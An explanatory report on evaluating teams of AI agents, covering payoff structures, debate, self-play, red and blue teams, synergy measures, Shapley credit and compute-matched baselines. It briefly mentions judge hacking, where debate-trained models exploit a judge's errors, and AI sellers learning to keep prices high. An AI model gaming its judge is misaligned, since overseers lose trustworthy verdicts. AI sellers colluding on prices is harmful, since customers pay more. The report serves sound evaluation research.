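# Evaluating cooperative and adversarial multi-agent AI: team synergy, self-play, red and blue teams, and debate

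## What changes when AI agents are evaluated together instead of alone?

Multi-agent evaluation tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems in groups, where they either work together on a task or compete over it. The older practice is to test one system at a time by setting questions and counting the right answers. That count is harder to interpret in a group, because what one system achieves depends partly on what the others do. People run group tests for different reasons. Some want to know whether a team of AI systems can solve problems that none of its members can solve alone. Developers of game-playing programs let a program compete with copies of itself, and security researchers set attacking systems against defending ones. Some safety researchers have two AI models argue before a judge, in the hope that the judge will learn the truth.

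### Agents and benchmarks

Most of these systems run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write text in reply to text. On its own, an LLM can only write text, so engineers wrap it in code that lets it act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. The harness assembles the prompts, passes the model's commands to outside tools and records the task's progress. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts a model and its harness as an agent only if they run in a loop, in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. An agent repairing a program, for instance, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. Papers on debate tend to use "agent"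 more loosely, for any model that answers a question and then reads what other models have written about it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a multi-agent system as a network of agents that interact and may adjust to each other's actions and goals, whether they cooperate or compete. The agents can be copies of one model or different models. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares a team of LLMs to a network of computers because each agent sees only its own part of the work, learns about the rest through messages, works at the same time as the others, and can fail. So one agent may act on outdated information or, unlike an agent working alone, overwrite what a teammate has just finished.

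A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators compare systems. The clearest benchmarks have ground truth, meaning a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the tested system or any judge believes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses two such benchmarks. One has 976 programming problems, with test cases that determine whether a solution works. The other, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 abstract puzzles, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches a hidden grid. Evaluators score a single model by giving it every problem and reporting the share it solves. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%. Much work can't be checked this way. Reid and colleagues mention law, where only a qualified practitioner can assess the output, and long-range planning, where nobody can look up the best plan.

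A single model's score varies with the wording of the prompt and with chance, and test questions may have leaked into the training data. Van Duijn and colleagues list further problems that arise when evaluating a group. A small change in one agent's output can affect everything the other agents do afterwards, which makes results hard to reproduce. When a group does better than a single agent, the gain may come from the collaboration, the rules for who speaks when, the carefully written prompts for each role, or just the extra computation that several agents use. Words such as "teamwork" and "discussion" also suggest human abilities that the exchange of messages may not involve.

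### What the agents stand to gain

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others. It sorts situations by their payoffs, the numbers that players receive for each combination of choices. In a test of AI, the evaluator or trainer sets the payoffs by deciding what to reward. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calls this decision "the single most consequential line in an environment specification". It also determines what the final score can be used for.

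In a **common-payoff** game, every player receives the same payoff, so they all gain or lose together. Suppose two agents, A and B, have to repair two modules of a program and cannot talk beforehand. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B repairs module 1 | B repairs module 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A repairs module 1** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A repairs module 2** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two of the four outcomes are perfect, and a planner in control of both agents would take either. Agents that choose separately and at random reach one of them only half the time. The other half of the time, they fail purely from miscoordination, since neither agent gains by letting the other down. Van Duijn and colleagues value such games as tests because a failure to cooperate can only come from a lack of ability. They cite the LLM-Coordination Benchmark, whose results on models of the GPT-4 generation are dated but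 illustrate the point. In Overcooked, a kitchen game in which everything is visible, LLM agents matched or beat programs trained specially for it. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each move requires thinking about what the partner believes, the best LLM agent reached about half the maximum score, and only with added steps for reasoning about the partner and checking its own moves.

A common payoff is convenient for the evaluator because the score directly measures the outcome of interest, such as whether both modules work. The score can also be based on speed. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents twenty programming subtasks and timed them. If a fraction *p* of the work can proceed in parallel, Amdahl's law says that *N* agents can finish at most 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*) times as fast as one agent. For five agents, that limit is about 3.6 times with *p* =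 0.9 and about 1.7 times with *p* = 0.5. Teams gained most on the parallel tasks, as the formula predicts, though those running GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of the limit even on those tasks. A shared score does not show how much each agent contributed. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as the multi-agent form of the credit assignment problem.

A game is **zero-sum** when one side's gain is the other's loss. The smallest standard example is matching pennies, where A wants the two coins to match and B wants them to differ.

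| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **A shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A win rate depends on both players, so it may not reflect one player's skill. In matching pennies, player A wins a round when both players show the same side of a coin. If A always shows heads and B shows heads three times in four, A wins 75% of the rounds. Against an opponent that always shows tails, A loses every round with the same strategy. Garrido-Merchán shows that the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with even odds, which wins nothing on average and leaves an opponent no pattern to exploit.

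A win rate shows which agent beat which. In matching pennies there is nothing else to know, but people who set AI systems against each other usually care about something outside the game, such as whether an answer is true, and the win rate may not reflect that. If two models argue over a sum and both have it wrong, one of them still wins. Two evenly matched models that improve at the same pace will each keep winning half the time. Evaluators therefore need to measure the quality of the answers separately, against ground truth.

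Most situations are **mixed-motive** games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs that Garrido-Merchán uses.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Garrido-Merchán calculates that if A cooperates half the time and B a quarter of the time, A averages 1.375 and B averages 2.625. An evaluator who ranks agents by their own payoff will therefore rank B higher, while one who cares about the joint result should want more agents like A. Because a single score is not enough, the benchmark *M3-BENCH* (2026) records what an agent earns and how often it cooperates,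 defects, and takes advantage of a cooperating partner. Van Duijn and colleagues (who class the prisoner's dilemma as competitive, though labels vary) point out that an LLM that fails to cooperate in such a game may be bad at coordinating or may be acting in its own interest, and the score does not show which.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, treat the three kinds as parts of a spectrum and argue that pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and only rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player nearly always gives some pair a reason to work together. AI research had nonetheless leaned towards conflict, with chess, Go and poker as its best-known examples. By their rough count, 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations of multi-agent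 work were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. Real arrangements also contain one kind within another. In the two-team games described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), such as football, teammates share a payoff while the teams play a zero-sum game against each other.

### Four practices and one question

Suppose a login function lets in anyone who submits an empty password. Whether the function rejects every wrong password is a question with a ground truth, because running it once on an empty password proves that the answer is no.

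In **peer debate**, several models answer the question, read one another's answers, revise their own and combine the results, usually by a vote. Two of three models might begin by calling the function safe while the third mentions the empty password. If one of the two then switches its answer, the vote is correct, but the third model could just as easily switch to the majority's answer instead. The models are meant to share a common payoff, measured by the accuracy of the final answer. Since one model in a successful team may have answered just as well alone, the team should be compared with its best member working alone. Researchers call it strong synergy when the team beats that member, though some also count a tie.

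**Self-play** trains a model by having it play with or against copies or earlier versions of itself. For example, one copy could write login functions while another tries to get past them, each scoring when the other fails. After enough rounds, the attacker will probably have tried an empty password and the writer will have learned to reject it. But if the attacker never tried an extremely long password, the writer may not have learned to guard against one, even if it wins every round. Evaluators therefore need to bring in opponents from outside the training run and, ideally, estimate exploitability, which is how much an opponent could gain by playing the best possible reply. Self-play has the same weakness in cooperative games. In the LLM-Coordination Benchmark, programs trained by reward scored almost perfectly at Hanabi with familiar partners but much worse with unfamiliar ones, whereas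 LLM agents with no special training for the game did just as well when the partner changed.

A **red team** looks for failures in a system, and a **blue team** tries to prevent or detect them. Both terms come from security and military exercises, and either team may consist of people, AI agents or a mixture. Here the red team would submit passwords until one worked, while the blue team repaired the function or set up an alarm for suspicious logins. The usual score is the share of attempts that succeed, which depends on both teams. If the red team never tries the empty password, it will report no break-ins even though the flaw remains. As with self-play, a low success rate is reassuring only if the defence has also been tested against attackers it did not prepare for.

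The fourth practice is **judged debate**. One model argues that the function is safe, another argues that it is not, and a human or AI judge decides which is correct. The judge may be a much weaker programmer than either model. Ideally, the second model suggests a test that even a weak judge can run, such as "try an empty password". Elasky and colleagues trace an early version of the idea to Irving and colleagues in 2018.

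The shared name causes real confusion. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists debate among competitive systems and then describes its benefit as better answers from the agents themselves, which is the aim of peer debate. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss under one heading a method in which models talk their way to a consensus and another in which two models take opposite sides while a third presides. Elasky and colleagues separate judged debate from the methods that rely on group discussion and a majority vote, and the useful thing to ask of any experiment is who settles the answer. In peer debate the participants do. In judged debate they compete for the verdict of someone else, so the payoff is normally zero-sum, and how often a debater wins is no guide to how often the judge is right. (The version that Elasky and colleagues tested is looser. A critic examines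 another model's solution and is free to agree with it, so both can win.)

The natural way to evaluate judged debate is to compare the same judge's performance with and without the debate. Elasky and colleagues had their judges label proposed solutions as correct or incorrect in several conditions. In one, the judge saw only the problem and the solution. In another, called open consultancy, it also read a defence by the model that had produced the solution, with no opponent. In the debate condition, it read arguments from both that model and a critic. They then checked the labels against the test cases and the hidden grids.

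Plain accuracy would have been misleading because the strongest programming model solved 73.7% of the problems, so a judge that approved all its solutions would be right nearly three times in four. The judges were scored with macro-F1 instead. For each of the two labels, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that label with the share of solutions deserving the label that it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The judge that approves everything gets about 0.85 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", which averages to 0.42. Checking verdicts against ground truth matters even more once developers train models to win debates, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, known as judge hacking, and its win rate will rise even though those verdicts are wrong.

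## How is a team's result measured, and when does it count as synergy?

Psychologists were comparing groups with individuals decades before anyone built teams of AI agents, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. In the 1960s and 1970s the psychologist Ivan Steiner developed a model of why groups fall short of what their members could achieve. Jorgensen (1973), in *Group Size*, states it as a subtraction:

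actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

Potential productivity is what the group would achieve if it made full use of its members' abilities. Process losses are the part of that potential the group misses when people get in each other's way, leave the work to others or ignore the one member who has the answer. Later versions of the formula add process gains, which are results that members achieve together but would not have reached separately.

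How much a group could achieve depends on the task. The University of Oregon teaching notes *Task performance* sort tasks by how the members' inputs combine. On an additive task, such as pulling a rope, the efforts add up and the group should exceed its best member. On a conjunctive task, the worst member determines the result, as in a chain of agents where any mistake ruins the product. On a disjunctive task, one good answer is enough, so the group should match its best member if it recognises who that is. Most question-answering tests for AI are disjunctive. On an additive task, it means little that a team beat its best member, since five agents will write more code in an hour than one.

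Gayle Hill's *Group Versus Individual Performance* (1982) reviews experiments that compared human groups with one individual, with the most competent of several people working separately, with those people's pooled answers, or with a mathematical prediction. A group can beat a typical individual and still lose to the most competent one. Hill found support for Steiner's process losses and some evidence of process gains.

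Patrick Laughlin studied tasks whose answers team members can demonstrate to one another. He and Ellis argued in 1986 that demonstrating a correct answer requires the members to agree on a system for solving the problem, such as arithmetic, and to have enough information to solve it. Members who can't solve it must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and those who can must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. An agent that notices that a login function accepts an empty password can prove this to its teammates by running the function, but an agent that remembers the right date for an obscure battle has no similar way to prove it.

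Even on problems of this kind, groups do not always equal their best member. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) asked four-person groups and four independent individuals to work out a hidden rule. The groups matched the best individual at rejecting implausible hypotheses, but only the second-best at finding correct ones. But in 2002, Laughlin and other colleagues reported that groups beat the best individuals on puzzles where letters stand for digits.

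### Weak and strong synergy

A team shows **weak synergy** if it scores above the average of its members working alone, and **strong synergy** if it matches or exceeds its best member working alone. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), which applies research on synergy to teams of LLMs, counts a tie as strong synergy. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) and the review *Collective intelligence in teams* (2022) require the team to do better than its best member. If ties count, a team that only repeats its best member's answers shows strong synergy, even though it costs several times as much to run as that member alone.

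Strong synergy is hard for people too. In the first of two experiments, Meslec and colleagues asked 146 students to imagine that they had survived a plane crash in northern Canada and to rank 12 items by their value for survival. The students ranked the items alone and then in 48 small groups, and the researchers compared each ranking with one by experts. The average group scored 5.50 points below its best member, the person who had ranked the items best alone, and 0.21 points below its members' mean score, with a standard deviation of about 7 points for both differences. Pappu and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that human groups usually reach weak synergy when nobody knows who the expert is, but the average group in this experiment did not reach it.

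To compare shortfalls across tests, Pappu and colleagues divide by the best member's score:

relative synergy gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

Suppose agents A, B and C answer 70, 60 and 50 of 100 questions correctly when they work alone, and 63 as a team. The team beat their individual average of 60, so it shows weak synergy, but it does not show strong synergy because A alone scored 70. The relative synergy gap is (70 − 63) / 70, or 10%. The gap would be zero if the team had tied with A, and negative if it had done better.

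However, 100 questions are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the team's score and A's score varied independently, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 7 points, so chance alone could plausibly produce this shortfall. Comparing the two question by question usually reduces the uncertainty, because both face the same easy and hard questions.

The percentage also depends on what the evaluator counts. For tasks scored by errors, Pappu and colleagues subtract the best member's error from the team's error and divide by the best member's error. If a team gets 90 of 100 questions right and its best member gets 95, the gap is about 5% when the evaluator counts correct answers, but 100% when the evaluator counts mistakes (10 against 5). So a large gap on a ranking task scored by errors and a small gap on a quiz scored by correct answers may reflect equally good teamwork.

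### Which best member?

In the example, the team is compared with A, the best member over the whole test, even on questions that B or C would have answered better. An evaluator can instead choose the best member for each question, so that a question counts as solved if at least one member solved it alone. Suppose that 88 questions meet this condition and no member solved the other 12. A perfect selector, which always picks a correct answer when a member has offered one, would then score 88. This score is the **at-least-one-correct ceiling**. Measured against it, the team's gap grows from 10% to 28%, although the team's answers are the same.

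Scoring below A is fairly serious evidence of failure, because the team could have scored 70 simply by letting A answer every question. No simple rule would reach 88. The team would need to side with C against A and B on exactly the questions where C is right, and it may have no way to tell which those are.

Part of the ceiling may be luck. If three agents that know nothing guess independently on multiple-choice questions with four options, each will score about 25%, but at least one will be right on about 58% of the questions. With ten such agents, the figure is 94%. Discussion could not pick out the correct guesses, because the agents have no way to tell them from the wrong ones. Adding even a poor member can never lower the ceiling, so larger teams will tend to look worse against it.

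The choice of reference score can change how a team's result is judged. Pappu and colleagues report a relative synergy gap of 41.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where the team scored 28% against a ceiling of 47.5%. The gap would be about 3% if measured against the best single model over the whole test, which scored 29%.

The ceiling is an upper limit only for a team that selects among the answers its members gave alone. If A supplies half of a proof and B the other half, the team may solve a problem that neither could solve alone.

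Fixing the best member for the whole test is the fairer comparison, but it is biased against the team if the evaluator picks that member by its score on the same test. If all three agents have a true ability of 60%, meaning they would each get 60% of such questions right in the long run, their scores on a 100-question test will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If that variation is independent between agents, the highest of the three scores will average about 64%. A team with a true ability of 62% will then score about two points below the apparent best member on average, even though it is better than every member. With ten equal agents, the highest score averages between 67% and 68%, so the bias grows with the number of members.

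The remedy is to choose the best member on one set of questions and compare it with the team on another. In *PACE*, a method for comparing multi-agent systems with single agents, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) warns of the same bias when an evaluator tries several versions of a single-agent baseline and keeps the highest score, and also recommends splitting the sample. Splitting is useful even though the team could have used the lucky member's answers, because a developer deciding whether to deploy the team or one of its members needs to know which will do better on new questions, where the luck won't carry over.

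### Finding the expert and using the expert

A team that does worse than its best member may have failed to identify that member, or may have identified it and still not used its answer. To separate these two problems, Pappu and colleagues test teams of four models that answer separately, discuss for four rounds and then vote. In one version of the experiment, the models rank survival items, and the researchers make one model the expert by giving it the reasoning behind an official ranking. The team is either told which model is the expert or not told, and the expert also does the task alone.

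The **identification gap** is how much the team improves when it learns who the expert is. The **leveraging gap** is how far the informed team still falls short of the expert alone. If A scored 70 alone, and the team of A, B and C rose from 63 to 65 once it learned that A was the strongest, the identification gap would be 2 points and the leveraging gap 5. The two gaps always add up to the team's original shortfall, which is 7 points here. In the experiments of Pappu and colleagues, the leveraging gap was the main problem.

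A leveraging gap could also arise because long conversations confuse the models, regardless of which agent is the expert. The researchers tested this by giving all four agents the expert's information. These teams ranked the items about as well as a single expert did, so conversation alone did not cause the gap.

It is harder to decide how firmly to tell the team about its expert. In the survival tasks, Pappu and colleagues named the expert and told the other agents to start from its ranking and change it only for a clear reason. When they had a program search for a more effective message on one task, the team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone, but the best message was essentially an order to copy the expert. Such an order can nearly close the leveraging gap without showing that the team can judge expertise. Because the gap depends on the message, evaluators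 should publish the message's wording along with the size of the gap.

On ordinary question sets, nobody can make one agent the expert in advance, so Pappu and colleagues used the answer key to name the agent that had done best on each question. If a team beats its best fixed member with this help, the result doesn't count as strong synergy, because the evaluator has given the team information it would lack in normal use.

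### When the members have separate payoffs

All these measures require that the members share one score. In a mixed-motive game each agent has its own payoff, so "the team's result" could mean several things. The simplest is **total welfare**, the sum of all the payoffs. The **share of the attainable optimum** is total welfare divided by the highest total that any combination of choices could produce.

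In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the highest possible total is 6, when both agents cooperate. The row for mixed choices is the earlier case in which A cooperates half the time and B a quarter of the time.

| | Payoffs of A and B | Total welfare | Share of optimum | Share, counting mutual defection as zero | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
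| Only B defects | 0, 5 | 5 | 83% | 75% | 0.50 |
| Mixed choices | 1.375, 2.625 | 4 | 67% | 50% | 0.16 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 33% | 0% | 0 |

The plain share can make a bad outcome look good. If the game's designer added 10 points to every payoff, no agent's incentives would change, but two defectors would earn 22 of a possible 26 points, or 85% of the optimum. Evaluators can avoid this by measuring from a natural low point, such as mutual defection, as in the fifth column. The formula is then (total − low point) / (highest total − low point).

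**Equality of outcome** needs its own measure because a total doesn't show how payoffs were divided. A common choice is the Gini coefficient, which sums the absolute differences between all pairs of payoffs, scaled by group size and average payoff. For two agents with non-negative payoffs, it equals the difference between them divided by twice their total, so it is 0 when both earn the same and 0.5 when one takes everything. Neither total welfare nor equality is enough alone, because two defectors earn equal but low payoffs, while a cooperator and the defector who exploits it reach a high total that goes entirely to the defector. In a repeated game, equality should also be calculated over the whole game, since two agents that take turns exploiting each other are very unequal in every round but end up equal, with an average total of 5 per round.

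Total welfare counts a point for one agent the same as a point for another, which is reasonable for identical agents but may not be for agents acting for different people. It also leaves out everyone who isn't a player. For example, two AI sellers that learn to keep prices high will score very well on total welfare, at their customers' expense.

### Credit within a team

When the members do share one score, the evaluator still has to solve the credit assignment problem mentioned earlier. The obvious test is to remove one member and run the team again. The change in the score is that member's **leave-one-out contribution**. Suppose that an evaluator runs every possible team that A, B and C can form, with these results:

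| Team | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 70 |
| B | 60 |
| C | 50 |
| A and B | 72 |
| A and C | 66 |
| B and C | 58 |
| A, B and C | 63 |

Removing A lowers the team's score from 63 to 58, so A's leave-one-out contribution is 5 points. Removing B instead raises the score to 66, and removing C raises it to 72, so their contributions are −3 and −9. The developer should probably drop only C, since A and B together beat A alone.

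These contributions add up to −7, so they can't be the members' shares of the team's 63 points. They can also mislead when members duplicate each other. If two agents both know the one fact that a task requires, removing either one doesn't change the result, so both get a contribution of zero, even though the team would fail if both were removed.

The **Shapley value**, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, solves both problems by considering every order in which the members could join. Each member's value is the average change in the score when it joins, taken over all the orders. For a team of *n* members, where *v*(*S*) is the score of a group *S* that does not include member *i*, the formula is

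φᵢ = Σ over all such *S* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which the members of *S* arrive before *i* and everyone else arrives after. Three members can join in six orders. C comes first in two of them and adds 50 points each time, counting an empty team as zero. When C joins A, the score falls from 70 to 66, and when C joins B, it falls from 60 to 58. In the other two orders, C comes last and the score falls from 72 to 63. The average of 50, 50, −4, −2, −9 and −9 is 12.7. The same calculation gives A 29.7 and B 20.7, and the three values add up to the team's 63 points, apart from rounding.

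C thus has a positive Shapley value even though the team would do better without it. The Shapley value includes credit for C's ability to answer half the questions alone, whereas the leave-one-out figure measures what C adds to these particular teammates. A developer deciding which agents to keep needs the leave-one-out figure. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing a reward, and it splits the credit evenly between the two agents that know the same fact.

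The drawback is that the number of runs required grows quickly with team size. Three members form 7 possible teams, but ten form 1,023, and each team may need many runs because scores vary by chance. Evaluators of larger teams therefore usually sample some of the orders in which members could join and average over those.

### Synergy as information

Researchers also use "synergy" to describe information that agents have only in combination, regardless of their scores. Suppose that three agents each see the result of one fair coin toss, written as 0 or 1, and the question is whether the number of ones is odd (the exclusive-or of the three bits). An agent learns nothing about the answer from its own toss, because the other two coins are equally likely to make the total odd or even. Two agents that share their results also learn nothing about the answer, because it still depends on the third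 coin. If all three share their results, they know the answer for certain.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Each coin alone provides zero bits of information about the answer, and so does each pair, but all three together provide one bit, which is enough to determine it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses this example to show why an evaluator can't judge what a team might gain from communication by examining its members one at a time, or even in pairs. An agent working alone can only guess, so it is right half the time. If the agents guess independently, at least one is right 87.5% of the time. A team that pools its coins and scores 100% therefore exceeds even this at-least-one-correct ceiling.

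Real evidence is rarely so pure. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend a method called partial information decomposition, which divides what several sources reveal about a target into parts. Information is redundant if more than one source has it, unique if only one source has it, and synergistic if it appears only when the sources are combined. For two sources, the total is

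joint information = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergistic

The information in source 1 alone equals the redundant part plus the part unique to source 1, and likewise for source 2. This leaves three equations with four unknowns, so researchers have to define one part before they can calculate the rest. A common choice sets the redundant part equal to the information in the less informative source. Riedl and Rosas warn that this may not suit every kind of data. For example, if two agents each see a different coin toss and the task is to give both results, each agent has one bit and together they have two. The rule gives one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, although the agents share no information and each has half the answer. Several other definitions exist, with requirements that partly contradict one another, and Riedl and Rosas advise choosing according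 to the data and the problem. The number of parts also grows so fast that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied such measures to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds when the ten numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 173 and all ten agents reason alike, the group keeps alternating between too low and too high, because ten guesses of 17 make 170 and ten guesses of 18 make 180. It can succeed if seven agents settle on 17 and three on 18, but then agents with the same feedback have to behave differently.

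Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which every agent had an invented personality, and 200 in which the agents also had to think about what the others might guess. For each pair of agents, he calculated how much their current guesses, taken together, revealed about their next guesses beyond what either revealed separately. He then shuffled the data to see how much apparent synergy would arise without real coordination. About 32% of the groups showed significant synergy on this measure, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A second measure compared how well the group's total error predicted its own next value against the sum of what the individual guesses predicted. Only about 3.5% of groups passed the threshold individually, fewer than chance would produce, but tests on all the groups combined were highly significant.

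The results also depend on technical choices. The main analysis reduces each guess to "high" or "low". When Riedl used three categories instead, the groups told to think about others showed synergy under one correction for chance patterns but not under a second. The other two sets of groups showed synergy only under the second. In some analyses he used the redundancy rule described above, which he called conservative. For two sources, however, the equations imply that overestimating redundancy raises the synergy estimate by the same amount. Subtracting the result for shuffled data may remove some of this excess.

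The share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between the three kinds of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this as a sign that groups need members who complement one another while pursuing the same goal. He measured synergy and redundancy over only the first ten rounds because successful groups stop early. Struggling groups have longer to develop patterns, which could make synergy look like a cause of failure. Groups running a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, also showed significant pairwise synergy when he combined their results, but at most 14% of them found the target under any of the instructions.

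Riedl also did not claim that ten agents do better than one. A single agent that named the total itself could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range after each reply. The task requires coordination only because the rules divide it among ten agents.

Informational synergy describes how evidence is distributed among the agents, or how their behaviour fits together, and a team can have a lot of it and still give wrong answers. The three agents with the coins have the maximum amount before they communicate, but if they never communicate, they will do no better than chance. If they do and one misreports its coin, the answer will be wrong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that agents have to disclose what they know, pass it on, combine it and interpret it correctly before the score can improve. A higher score also does not prove that the agents pooled any evidence.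 When every agent receives the same prompt, their messages cannot add information about the answer, but the team may still do better than one agent because it uses more computation.

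## Which single-agent baseline makes the comparison fair?

A team that beats its best member may still have had an unfair advantage, because a team usually makes more model calls than a single agent. If *K* agents exchange messages for *T* rounds, they make about *K* × *T* calls. Three agents that debate for two rounds make six calls, while a single agent that answers once makes one. If the team scores higher, the cause may be the messages the agents exchanged or the five extra calls.

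Extra model calls can improve accuracy even when agents don't communicate. If a model answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will be correct 68% of the time. (For a model that is right only 40% of the time, majority voting would lower accuracy to 32%.) Researchers call this method self-consistency when one model supplies all the answers. A model can also do better by reasoning for longer before it answers. A fair comparison therefore needs an **equal-resource baseline**, a system without communication that may use as much of a resource as the team does, where the evaluator chooses the resource.

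### What to hold equal

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi designed PACE (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation) to make that decision explicit. Evaluators record six resources for both systems: thinking tokens, total tokens, monetary cost, time, the number of independent answers, and calls to outside tools, such as a program that runs tests. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Thinking tokens are those used for reasoning, while the total includes prompts and every message an agent reads.

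No single-agent baseline will match a team on all six resources, and resources measured in different units, such as dollars and seconds, can't be added into one total. The evaluator therefore has to choose which resources to compare before looking at the results. Someone who chose afterwards could often find a resource on which their favoured system looked good.

PACE defines a system as having no communication if no model call takes another line of reasoning's output as input and a fixed rule, such as a vote, combines the answers. One long chain of reasoning fits this definition, as does a vote among different models, but a system where a model reads nine answers and picks the best doesn't. Published comparisons fall into four categories, depending on the baseline they use.

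| Category | Baseline | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| A | One answer from one "greedy" pass, in which the model always picks the likeliest next token | The total gain, with communication and extra computation mixed together |
| B | Several independent answers combined without communication, with no resource verified as equal | Whether communication adds anything to repeated sampling |
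| C | A baseline under the same stated limit, such as a cap on thinking tokens | How the two compare under that limit |
| D | A baseline measured at many levels of spending | How the team compares with a baseline at about its own cost |

The category letters describe what the evaluator matched and do not rank the baselines. For example, a Category B vote over 50 answers may be harder to beat than a Category C baseline with a tight cap.

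Token use can rarely be matched exactly, and most conclusions don't need it to be. Suppose a debate scores 70% and uses 20,000 tokens per question. If a vote scores 71% with 14,000 tokens, the debate has no advantage at its token budget, since the vote scores higher within that budget. If the vote scores 68% with 14,000 tokens, the comparison is inconclusive, because a larger vote might have matched the debate. If it scores 68% with 22,000 tokens, the debate outperforms that vote with fewer tokens.

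Under PACE's directional rule, a gain counts only against a baseline that uses at least as much of the chosen resources as the multi-agent system. A baseline that does as well as the system while using no more of those resources rules out a gain. With real scores, the evaluator also has to allow for chance. Even a gain that counts applies only to that baseline, and another arrangement without communication might still do better than the system.

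The check that takes the least compute is a vote over the debaters' first-round answers, as in *Debate or Vote* (2025). It requires no new model calls and always uses less compute than the full debate, so if it does as well, the later rounds were unnecessary.

### How many samples does a debate cost?

To credit a debate with a gain at equal tokens, the evaluator needs to know how many independent answers the same tokens would buy. Let a prompt have *c* tokens and an answer *ℓ* tokens, so that one sample costs *c* + *ℓ*. The debate makes *KT* calls of this size. In every round after the first, each of the *K* agents also reads the *K* − 1 answers that the others wrote in the round before, which adds (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*ℓ* tokens. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives

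samples = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*, with *r* = *ℓ* / (*c* + *ℓ*)

Here *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. With three agents, two rounds, and prompts and answers of 400 tokens each, *r* = 0.5 and one sample uses 800 tokens. The debate's six calls use 4,800 tokens, and in the second round the agents read a total of six 400-token messages, which adds 2,400. The total is 7,200 tokens, or nine samples. An evaluator who compares this debate with a vote over three answers, because the debate has three agents, gives the vote only a third of the debate's tokens.

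With five agents, three rounds and the same *r*, a debate uses as many tokens as 35 samples. If every agent rereads all the earlier messages, including its own, the second term becomes ½*K*²*T*(*T* − 1)*r* and the total rises to more than 52 samples. The formula assumes that all answers have the same length and counts a token read the same as a token written, so evaluators should count the tokens in their logs where they can.

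### Separating computation from coordination

Let *f* be the best accuracy that any system without communication could reach on the team's budget. The team's lead over a single pass then splits into two parts:

team − single pass = (*f* − single pass) + (team − *f*)

The first bracket is the effect of extra computation and the second is the effect of coordination. Evaluators can't measure *f* directly, because they can't try every possible system, so they usually use the score of a large vote instead. If a system better than the vote exists, the true coordination effect is smaller than their estimate.

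Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. A single greedy pass got 40.8% right, and five copies that debated for three rounds got 56.7%, about 16 points more. A vote over 16 independent answers got 58.1% and used fewer tokens, about 14,000 per question compared with the debate's 19,600. Extra computation therefore added about 17 points, and coordination subtracted about 1.5. The single pass was also an unusually weak baseline, since 16% of its answers were unreadable and counted as wrong, compared with about 4% of the calls in the debate.

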